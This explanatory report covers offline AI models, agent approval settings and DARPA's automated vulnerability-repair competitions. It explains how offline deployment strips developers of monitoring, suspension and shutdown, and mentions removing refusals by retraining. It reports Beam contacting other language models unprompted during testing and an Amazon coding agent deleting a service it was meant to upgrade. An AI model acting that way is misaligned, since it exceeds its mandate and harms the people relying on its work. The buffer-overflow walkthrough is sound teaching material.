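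Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 23 billion, so all 501 billion have to be available. At 4 bits per parameter, the 23 billion used for one token would take up only 11.5 GB, but a 32 GB laptop could realistically hold a model of just 40 billion parameters or so. A headquarters with a server room can therefore run a large model offline, while a patrol with a laptop has to use a much smaller one.

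### What the developer loses and the customer gains

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described safeguards in the commercial version of Claude that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The court said Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but that the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

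The developer also loses the power to suspend an account, because someone who runs a copy of the model offline does not have one. Anthropic has used that power to cut off the Chinese Communist Party's use of Claude, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Third, the developer loses the ability to correct a model quickly. If it learns that a certain prompt tricks its cloud model into giving dangerous instructions, it can add a filter for every customer the next day. An offline copy keeps the flaw until the customer installs a fix. The court found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model the way companies update conventional software. It has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon then repeats its tests on the new model.

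Finally, a developer can switch off a faulty version of a model it hosts in the cloud, but it can only ask customers to stop using one that runs offline. If the weights are open, the developer may not know who has them.

The customer benefits because its prompts stay private and nobody can cut it off in the middle of its work. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic had no "kill switch" for Claude on classified systems, according to a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), so the Pentagon already had the protection it accused the company of threatening.

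A static model also behaves in use as it did in testing, which matters as much to a hospital that has checked a model on its own records as to an army. But an offline copy still has the behaviors its developer trained into it, including any hidden restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government feared restrictions of this kind. Running a model offline also doesn't make its supplier easy to replace. ASIS International put the time needed to remove Claude from Pentagon systems at three months or more.

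### The air-gapped products of Microsoft and Google

In May 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports a Microsoft executive's claim that this was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The team started in 2022, unsure how to do it, and spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

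The claim to be first is true only of leading closed models. Meta had released Llama 2 for download in July 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware could run it offline.

Microsoft also stressed that its model was static, so it could read secret files without learning from them. Models in the ordinary cloud don't learn as they answer either, and their weights change only if the developer trains them again, possibly on users' conversations. Isolation gives the agencies stronger assurance that their conversations will never reach the developer.

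Google sells its on-premises cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, in air-gapped and connected forms. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped form as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies, while the connected form runs on the customer's hardware and lets Google manage the software. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped form on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). By then, the US government had approved the platform for Secret and Top Secret projects, according to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*. Google also offers a rugged version for what it calls the tactical edge. Although the term is military, TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment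 to date* lists disaster zones and remote research stations as places to use it.

In February 2026, Microsoft expanded its own offer, announcing that customers anywhere could run Azure Local, a version of its cloud software for their own buildings, with no connection at all (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). "Qualified customers" could add large AI models through a product called Foundry Local. Microsoft promised to support updates for these customers too, so they still depend on the company, though less often. Foundry Local also runs small language models on laptops, desktops and other devices, according to ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials*.

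### Open-weight models for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements included Nvidia and Reflection for open-weight models. The Los Angeles Times reports that Michael told CNBC the department wanted a wider range of suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic. An open-weight model gives the Pentagon more independence than a second supplier would, because it could keep using the model even if the developer objected.

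The licence can also settle in advance which uses are allowed, the issue that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Reflection planned to release Beam under Apache 2.0, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). That licence doesn't restrict what people use the software for, so it gives everyone roughly the freedom that the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. Nvidia's agreement mentions limits, but a source told the Los Angeles Times that they only require use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law.

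The Pentagon can also retrain open models and remove refusals it dislikes. TechSpot quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that open source improves safety and security. He has a point about testing, because many outsiders can look for faults. But nobody can tell what a model will do just by inspecting its weights, and an opponent can download the same file and search it for weaknesses.

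Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October, five months after the Pentagon announced the agreement, and FutureSearch says the model shipped on 16 October. Reflection trained a separate model for safety, then trained Beam to imitate both that model and a more capable one. Customers who run a model on their own might not install filters, so it makes sense to build safety into the weights, though customers can still train it out.

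Beam's behaviour shows what a developer might miss when a model runs offline. When Reflection gave it web access, the model began looking for other language models and sending them questions. Reflection noticed because it was running the tests, but after release only the customer can notice such behaviour.

The available evidence suggests that Reflection designed Beam for commercial purposes, though the early agreement raises the possibility that the Pentagon influenced the design. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) describes a model for business customers and developers who want cheap coding and agent software. Reflection had concentrated on open models since it emerged publicly in 2025, and it also joined a deal to build AI for South Korea. The Pentagon may have added to Reflection's prestige with investors, which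 could have helped it build Beam sooner, but no Pentagon payment or technical requirement has been made public.

### Why OpenAI kept its models in the cloud

OpenAI took the opposite approach in its classified agreement of February 2026, which keeps its models in the cloud and off edge devices (computers at the place of use, such as those in a vehicle or a drone). OpenAI said that cloud deployment lets it run and update its own classifiers, and so check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. It also argued that the agreement could not lead to fully autonomous weapons, because these "would require edge deployment".

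The argument about weapons is too broad. A weapon whose link is jammed needs its software on board, but one with a reliable link could take instructions from a distant model. A model at headquarters could also choose targets for simpler software on a drone to attack. The argument about classifiers is stronger, because OpenAI's arrangement preserves most of the controls that Anthropic gave up when it delivered Claude Gov. But it depends on OpenAI's cleared staff having enough access to a classified network to use those controls.

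The condition covers only the models in that agreement, which withheld their weights from the Pentagon. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in August 2025, half a year before the Pentagon accepted the agreement, OpenAI released an open-weight model in two sizes. Anyone could download it and run it offline, so an army could install it on an edge device without asking OpenAI. OpenAI had won its first Pentagon contract two months before the release, but Goldman attributes the release to OpenAI's wish to stop being on the "wrong side of history" about openness.

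### Who wanted offline models first

The dates and named customers give a mixed picture.

| Date | Offline product | First known users | Did defence or intelligence come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini Nano, a small model on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone | Phone owners | No |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 on an isolated Microsoft cloud | US intelligence agencies | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Anyone | No |
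| August 2025 | Gemini on Google's air-gapped platform | Three Singaporean agencies, KDDI, Liquid C2 | At the same time as others |
| February 2026 | Large models on Microsoft's Foundry Local | None named | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Beam | Businesses and developers | The Pentagon signed first, but the model was public |

Google named the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, the technology company Liquid C2 and the Singaporean agencies among the early customers for on-premise Gemini. One of those agencies, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, belongs to Singapore's defence ministry. Another, GovTech, builds digital services for the public. At the Singapore launch, which Computer Weekly covered in *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, gave a reason for the purchase that was unrelated to combat: "We do not want to send our data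 to services all over the world."

Much of the civilian demand comes from governments wary of foreign clouds. In Microsoft's announcement, the head of Proximus Luxembourg, a telecoms company, calls digital sovereignty a "strategic necessity" for his country. Factories want local models for speed, much as the military does. Samsung SDS, the Korean group's technology arm, told Google that running Gemini on site lets it inspect products and predict machine failures without waiting for a distant data centre. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) lists cost and the chance to train a model on private data as other reasons companies choose open weights.

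There is less evidence about banks and hospitals. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale brings Gemini on premises via Google Distributed Cloud* lists finance and healthcare among the target markets for an air-gapped service, but this doesn't show that companies in those markets have bought it. DBS, the bank in Computer Weekly's article, runs about 30 percent of its older kinds of AI in Google's cloud. Some regulated companies evidently accept a connected service if they are satisfied with its location and security.

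Microsoft's GPT-4 project is the best candidate for spillover. Microsoft served an intelligence customer first and offered large models for disconnected use more widely 21 months later. Some intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon, though others, including the CIA, do not. The project could have taught Microsoft how to run a large model in isolation, but no public record shows that its code or engineers moved to Foundry Local, so it does not meet the path test. Civilian demand would probably have led to such a product anyway. Intelligence money may have made it available sooner, and the security approvals that Google and Microsoft obtained for government work may have reassured civilian buyers.

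Claude Gov is a clearer case of a model moving from military to civilian users. According to the California court, Anthropic offered this version of Claude to all three branches of government in August 2025, five months after the Pentagon began using it. But the new customers were still part of the government, and nothing in the court's account suggests that they wanted it because it could run offline.

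## Agent software sold to both armed forces and companies

A language model produces only text, and needs other software to turn that text into actions such as placing an order or sending a drone somewhere. That software also controls when a person has to approve an action, so a bank and an army can run the same model and give it very different amounts of freedom. Several companies sell this kind of software to both armed forces and businesses.

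### How the software around a model works

Suppose a hospital has an agent that keeps its pharmacy stocked. The software around the model repeats a short cycle:

1. It gives the model the user's request, the stock records and a list of tools, such as "look up stock" and "place order".
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as 200 bags of saline.
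3. The software checks whether this agent has permission to use that tool.
4. It checks whether the tool needs approval. If so, it shows the order to a pharmacist and waits.
5. It places the order, records it in a log, and gives the model the result.

Permissions limit what an agent can ever do, while an approval step requires a person to agree each time. Glean, which sells AI software for office work, keeps them as separate controls, so an employee may have access to a tool but still need to approve the changes it makes. An agent with narrow permissions and no approval step can be safer than one with broad permissions and a user who approves requests without reading them. A log of the agent's actions can't prevent a mistake, but it helps people find out afterwards what went wrong.

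### Palantir's AIP and Maven

Palantir began in 2003, selling mainly to intelligence agencies, and later expanded into business software. In 2023 it released its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data and tools, for both companies and armed forces, McKay reported in *Palantir Announces Artificial Intelligence Platform for Enterprise and Military Use*. The company's military demonstration that year emphasised control. Customers could set what each model was allowed to see and do, and the software recorded every action, AI News reported. The demonstration also included a human operator, who did little except agree, according to Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war*.

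Maven is older than AIP. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and Palantir became its main industry partner after Google left in 2018. According to unpublished Palantir documents cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system "is powered by the Palantir Platform" and uses language models through AIP. Its tools include Maven Agent Studio, Maven Logic and Maven Threads, and Palantir has sold general-purpose tools called AIP Agent Studio, AIP Logic and AIP Threads. Maven therefore appears to be largely the same software with added military functions, such as marking possible targets in drone video and ranking the aircraft that could strike them.

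The general version has a setting that lets an agent change a customer's data either automatically or only after the user confirms, according to *Tools*, a page of Palantir's product documentation. A reply to AryanThadani02's *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a question on Palantir's user forum, explains the difference. With the manual setting, the agent fills in a form that the user can correct before anything happens. With the automatic setting, the agent makes the change unless it lacks information. The change could be a corrected address or a message to another computer system.

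Maven may well have the same switch, but its documentation is not public. Palantir's representatives have described an equally flexible approach to targeting. In Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, their example is a message sent through the platform to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt, within the law, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". Palantir thus lets both military and commercial customers choose how much to automate. It may not know what they choose, because many of both run the software themselves, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026).

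Since the approval step is in Palantir's software, the Pentagon can change it without changing the model. In March 2026, during the dispute over Claude, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." According to Vincent, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved to other companies' models by September. If the Pentagon wanted Maven to require approval less often, Palantir could change a setting, and ordinary ChatGPT users would not notice. This is a good reason to expect some military requirements to stay in military products.

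### Palantir's government and commercial revenue

Palantir started with intelligence work and has since built a large civilian business. The table compares its U.S. revenue in the third quarters of 2024 (Stocktwits, *Palantir Stock On Track To Open At Record High Following Beat-And-Raise Q3*), 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales*, 2026) and 2026 (Palantir, 2026).

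| Third quarter | US government ($ million) | US commercial ($ million) | Government share of US revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 320 | 179 | 64% |
| 2025 | 486 | 397 | 55% |
| 2026 | 953 | 984 | 49% |

In two years, Palantir's government revenue tripled and its commercial revenue grew five and a half times as large. In the third quarter of 2026, American companies for the first time paid Palantir more than the American government did. The company expects revenue of about $8.53 billion for all of 2026, including at least $3.56 billion from US commercial customers.

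These figures are a rough guide to the split between military and civilian work, because government revenue includes sales to civilian agencies and a commercial customer may make weapons. Commercial growth may also slow. Palantir's revenue from US commercial customers rose 148 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the US commercial contracts it signed that quarter were worth 11 percent more than those it signed a year earlier.

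Palantir has clearly expanded from selling its products to government to selling them to business, but these sales don't show who shapes the products now. Palantir may be where the makers of integrated circuits were in 1967, when the federal share of their sales fell below half. But it still gets about half of its American revenue from the government, a far larger share than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is known to get. It therefore has more reason than they do to listen to the Pentagon.

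### Lattice, Hivemind and Scale AI's planning agents

Anduril and Shield AI also began with government security work, but they have moved much less into civilian markets. Anduril's Lattice combines data from cameras, radar and other sensors, and can direct drones and other equipment. It was used early on in surveillance towers on the US border, where it picks out people and vehicles so that agents don't have to monitor screens constantly. Anduril later added tools that let outside developers connect their own equipment to Lattice, though its best-known partners are defence suppliers.

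Shield AI's Hivemind software flies aircraft without a pilot, satellite navigation or a radio link. The company first used it in a small drone that explores buildings ahead of soldiers, a clear case of military demand for software that works without a connection. It has since packaged Hivemind so that other manufacturers can put it in their own aircraft. Most of the announced uses are military, so Hivemind has spread more within the defence industry than outside it.

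Scale AI moved from commercial to military work. It started in 2016 and became known for labelling images for self-driving car companies. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose it to lead Thunderforge, a project to build agents that help military staff draft plans and test them in simulations. Scale partnered with Microsoft for language models and with Anduril for its Lattice software. The military version needed data and simulations that a business would not have.

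It is unclear whether any of these three companies uses the same approval settings for military and civilian customers. The settings would also have different effects in different products. A plan from Scale's software has no effect until a commander adopts it, so people can review it even if the software does not require approval. Hivemind may have to choose a route while nobody can communicate with the aircraft, so its operators have to set limits before take-off. A company that made office agents would learn little from Hivemind about when an agent should ask an employee for approval.

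### Agents on GenAI.mil

The agent-building tool on GenAI.mil is an example of spin-on, the military adoption of commercial technology. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Google added Agent Designer on 10 March 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Five months earlier, Google had launched Gemini Enterprise, a business product that also lets people build agents without writing code. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, staff would be able to build agents that could carry out multi-step tasks, read various data sources and be shared with colleagues.

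Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). An official said staff were using the agents about 180,000 times a week, which is fewer than two uses per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of uses, most of the others probably went unused. The total has since passed half a million agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page.

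Popular agents draft ordinary staff documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise. Staff are supposed to review each draft before submitting it, but the software may not enforce this rule. The official also said that the agents' security authorization "defines clear operational boundaries", but did not explain what they were.

Pentagon officials say they are following the commercial sector. Michael said the department was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world", according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the January 2026 strategy memo made this official policy by requiring the department to deploy the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Models deployed on that schedule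 have therefore already been designed for public use.

The same memo ordered a project called Agent Network to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to attacking targets. Those agents could need features that office workers have not requested.

Some agents built by military teams have already reached civilian users. A Pentagon task force that builds agents with military units also made one for the White House's World Cup task force, working with the FBI and the Coast Guard. Its leader said the agent cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. However, the agent served a particular event, and there is no sign that it changed a commercial product.

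### Coding agents and tool connections

Military agents also depend on parts that developers first built for commercial programmers, and coding agents are the clearest example. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May. In March 2026 Michael praised Claude's coding and said Codex was "coming up strong". CSIS thinks the Pentagon or Palantir may use such agents to write Maven's software, but neither has confirmed it.

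The methods for connecting models to tools have a similar history. In 2023 OpenAI began training its models to produce tool calls in a fixed format, so that programmers could link the models to other software. Palantir now offers a "native" mode that relies on this ability. It is faster than Palantir's other method, which describes the tools in ordinary text, and it lets the model use several tools at once. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to data and tools. Its early users were mostly companies that made software for programmers, and Palantir later added support for it.

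Palantir's native mode supports only some models and tools. If a frontier developer changes how its models call tools, Palantir may have to adapt both its military and commercial products. In tool calling, commercial developers influence military agents more than the Pentagon influences commercial ones.

### The setting that lets an agent act without asking

Armed forces and companies both had settings for skipping human approval long before language models. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which entered service in the 1980s, has a mode that engages incoming missiles automatically unless an operator intervenes. In the same period, the Unix program fsck asked the user before repairing a damaged file system, but it had an option that answered "yes" to every question in advance.

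The earliest well-known language-model agent with a setting for acting without approval is Auto-GPT, a free program that Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, released in March 2023. It normally asked the user to authorize each step, but it soon had a "continuous mode" that ran without asking, which its instructions recommended against. Palantir demonstrated AIP for defence about a month after Auto-GPT appeared. Customers in that demonstration could adjust what models were allowed to do, but the operator still approved actions, so it is unclear whether AIP could already run without approval. Palantir's later documentation for customers of all kinds includes a setting that lets it do so.

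Similar settings are now common in business software. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three choices for each tool an agent might use. "Always Ask" shows the user a card to approve or reject, "Always Allow" runs the tool without a prompt, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. Glean lets users turn off confirmation for individual applications. In August 2025, Amazon's design guidance for software developers added Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), which gives advice on asking users to authorize an agent's actions.

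Programmers have reason to want the setting, since an agent fixing a program may run dozens of small tests and a person gains little by approving each one. The risks also appear in civilian use. Breaking Defense recounts a report that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, deleted a service it was supposed to upgrade and caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro reportedly did not need a person's approval first.

The setting therefore fails the origin test for language-model agents. Air-defence crews had something similar decades earlier, but no known code or design links their equipment to Auto-GPT. AIP does provide a path between the sectors, because armed forces and companies use closely related software. But Palantir launched AIP for both at the same time, and people with no defence customers were building the same feature, so military demand probably made little difference to whether office agents got it.

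Palantir's data controls are a better candidate for spillover. An intelligence agency has to hide some records from some of its own staff and track who has read what. Palantir designed software for such agencies before it had many commercial customers. According to Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio*, its business agents use the same security model as the rest of the platform, which restricts the data a model can reach. Banks and hospitals have long needed similar controls for legal reasons, so they would have bought them from someone. But a company that uses AIP may have stricter limits on its agents partly because Palantir's early customers were intelligence agencies.

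## How DARPA's cyber competitions produced machines that find and repair software flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two cyber competitions, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025). Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which is software that finds flaws in other software, proves they exist and repairs them without human help. Teams could not help their systems once a scored event began, whereas a company that buys an AI agent can often choose whether the agent must ask before it acts.

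### Why DARPA excluded people

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) permitted "no human assistance" in any of a system's reasoning, "including reverse engineering and patch formulation". Teams that broke the rule faced disqualification. Teams didn't have to attend the 2016 final, since DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* stated that a system programmed to work without help "may compete on its own".

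DARPA's stated reasons for the competitions were mostly about skilled labour. The armed forces run much of the same commercial software as industry, and people keep finding new flaws in it. The first competition's rules called analysing code by hand "an artisan process, often requiring skilled analysts to spend weeks or months" on one problem. DARPA wanted "the speed and scale of automation" together with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts". DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*, written during the final, described the goal as protecting software "at computer, rather than human, speeds". The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, gave a similar reason for the second competition in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), saying that finding and repairing flaws with current methods "is slow, expensive, and depends on a limited workforce".

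The need for speed is a weaker reason to skip human authorization in software repair than in defending a ship against incoming missiles. If an analyst needs weeks to write a repair and a machine needs an hour, a person can spend another hour checking the machine's work and still save most of that time. The ban on human help made more sense as a condition of the test, because judges could not have measured what the machines could do on their own if experts had helped.

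### Inside a cyber reasoning system

The program below has a common flaw. It reads a message that starts with a four-byte code and a one-byte length, then copies a name of that length into memory.

```c
void set_name(void) {
    char name[16];                      // room for 16 bytes
    unsigned int code = read_number();  // bytes 1 to 4 of the message
    unsigned int len = read_byte();     // byte 5: length of the name, 0 to 255
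    if (3 * code + 7 == 3000007) {
        read_bytes(name, len);          // copy len bytes into name
        save(name, len);
    }
}
```

The programmer reserved 16 bytes but forgot to check that the name fits. If a message gives the length as 200, the program writes 184 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever the computer keeps there. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

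A cyber reasoning system could deal with this flaw in five steps:

1. **Fuzzing.** The system feeds the program altered copies of sample messages and watches for a failure. It also records which lines each message reaches, and keeps altering the messages that reach new ones. Here it gets stuck at the "if", because only one of about 4.3 billion possible codes passes. At 10,000 tries a second, testing them all would take about five days.
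2. **Symbolic execution.** The system treats the code as an unknown, *c*, and collects the conditions for reaching the copying line. It then solves 3*c* + 7 = 3,000,007, which gives *c* = 1,000,000. The fuzzer takes a message with that code and starts changing the length. Of the 256 possible lengths, 239 are too long.
3. **Proof.** The system saves a message that makes the program fail, such as one with the code 1,000,000, the length 200 and 200 bytes of filler. This proves that the flaw is real, whereas a tool that only reads code can raise false alarms.
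4. **Repair.** The system adds a line just before the copy: `if (len > sizeof name) return;`. The program now ignores any name longer than 16 bytes.
5. **Test.** The system runs the proof again to check that it no longer works, then sends ordinary messages to check that the program still does its job.

The last step matters because a bad repair can also make the proof fail. If the system had written `>=` instead of `>`, the program would be safe but would reject a valid name of exactly 16 bytes. If it had blocked only length 200, it would have made the proof fail, but 238 other lengths would still overrun the space.

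Real systems do many of these things at once. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) describes how Mechanical Phish, a finalist in 2016, ran a fuzzer alongside symbolic execution, with each passing useful inputs to the other. Its job was also harder than the example suggests, because the first competition gave systems only binaries, the compiled instructions that a processor runs. They had to find and repair flaws without seeing the source code.

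### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA launched the competition in June 2014 and released an operating system for it called DECREE. According to LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016), it was built on Linux but had its own program format and allowed far fewer system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system). DARPA (2014) called it "incompatible with any other software in the world". The incompatibility made the contest safer, since an attack written for DECREE would not run against an ordinary computer, but also less realistic.

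In the 2015 qualifying event, the systems had 24 hours to secure 131 programs they had never seen. Seven went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016: Mayhem, Xandra, Mechanical Phish, Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy. The final ran for 96 rounds, in which each system defended its own copies of a shared set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies.

In the qualifying event, a system could prove a flaw by crashing the program, but the final required something closer to a real attack. A system had to either crash a rival's program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, which represented taking control of the program, or leak four bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data.

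Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. For each challenge in each round, the formula was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repaired program failed its tests, ran more than 5 percent slower, or used over 5 percent more memory. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked. If a system's program worked perfectly, no rival proved a flaw in it, and the system successfully attacked three rivals, it scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

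Multiplying the terms was meant to stop teams from neglecting one part of the job, but it also penalized repairs. Installing one took the program offline for a round, which reduced that round's score to zero. Leaving aside points for its own attacks, a system lost two points by installing a repair and one point in each round that a rival broke in. A repair therefore raised the score only if it prevented break-ins in more than two rounds. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenges, so Price and colleagues concluded that systems would have scored more by waiting for an attack before repairing anything.

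Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, attributes this inactivity to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Mayhem could still win partly because an untouched program earned two points a round as long as nobody broke it. Mayhem then entered DEF CON's hacking contest against human teams and finished last. DARPA had shown that a machine could find and repair flaws on its own, but not that it could reason better than experts.

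In the final, some systems also made mistakes that an engineer watching the scores could have corrected, but nobody could step in. One team had removed some of its system's logic at the last minute, and the system kept running repairs that scored zero for availability, despite repeated feedback. At least two systems badly slowed their own programs with faulty repairs. Another sometimes replaced a working attack with a random guess.

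### What the AI Cyber Challenge changed

DARPA ran its second competition with ARPA-H, a similar research agency for health. This competition replaced the artificial programs with real open-source software written in C and Java. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, the network analyser Wireshark, and software for medical records and images. Systems received the source code and no longer attacked each other.

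Seven of 42 teams reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours in summer 2025. Each finalist had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

The most detailed analysis is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' full database and the code of all seven systems. Many of the researchers worked on Team Atlanta, the winner, and a gift from that team helped fund the study, so their judgments about the team's design deserve some caution, though the scores come from the organisers.

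The organisers modelled the tasks on ordinary software development. A system might have 12 hours to search a whole project, as if developers were about to release it, or six hours to find what a recent change had broken. It might also have to decide whether a warning from a code-scanning tool was a false alarm. Most of the planted flaws were new, though based on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

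| What the system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof | 1 to 2 |
| A repair | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a scanner's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Except for bundles, a late submission could earn as little as half the points of an immediate one. Wrong submissions reduced a system's total for a project, but only slightly at first. A system lost 6 percent if half its submissions were wrong and 13 percent if 60 percent were. The organisers set these values according to how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. This civilian measure of usefulness gave teams a reason to build something a software company might want.

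The second competition also gave people a larger role, since its ban on human help covered writing repairs but not approving them. In 2016 a system installed its own repairs on a running computer, whereas in 2025 it submitted each repair as a proposed change to the source code. The organisers checked these changes after the event, partly by hand, and Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report, that the manual checks counted towards the score. Open-source projects work in much the same way, with a maintainer deciding which proposed changes to accept.

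### What language models added

In the example program, a language model could read the code, detect that nothing checks the length, work out the right value for the first four bytes and write a script that produces the message. It could also write the repair. Earlier systems mostly needed separate, specialised methods for these tasks.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on all 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, whose programs often need inputs with more complicated structure. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed. Language models helped most when a recent change to the code showed where to look, or when an input had to follow a strict format such as PDF. They did badly when they had to carry out several steps of encryption without a mistake.

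This comparison probably captures most of the models' contribution, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because nobody reran the systems with the models switched off and some teams had also improved their fuzzers.

The teams relied on language models to very different degrees. Team Atlanta, which combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, used language models alongside fuzzing and symbolic execution, and had eight different agents for writing repairs. Theori, which came third, mostly used language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Theori's leader, Tyler Nighswander, as saying that the team's system would still work without its non-AI part.

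### Flaws found and repaired

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws but later corrected the number to 63. The systems repaired 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found, though DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. These results were considerably better than those of the semifinal a year earlier, when DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws (37 percent) and repaired 15 (25 percent).

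The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and said the systems repaired 11. All 11 were in Java, according to CyberScoop, and the systems repaired none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws and 12 repairs. Their count may be more complete because DARPA published its figures on the day it announced the winners.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task, not per repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof, a repair, a verdict or a bundle, so one flaw could account for several. The presentation also gives total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 tasks at that average. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after excluding duplicates, so DARPA's average may include many duplicates.

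The table uses their data to give a more practical measure. Its last column divides each team's total spending in the final by its number of correct repairs, so it includes the cost of finding the flaws.

| Team | Score | Correct repairs, of those submitted | Spending | Cost per correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $2,100 |
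| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The average is about $3,600, more than 20 times DARPA's figure. That could still be cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, but the average excludes the cost of developing the systems and having people check the repairs.

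Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark filled about a terabyte of disk space. The computer that coordinated Lacrosse's system ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

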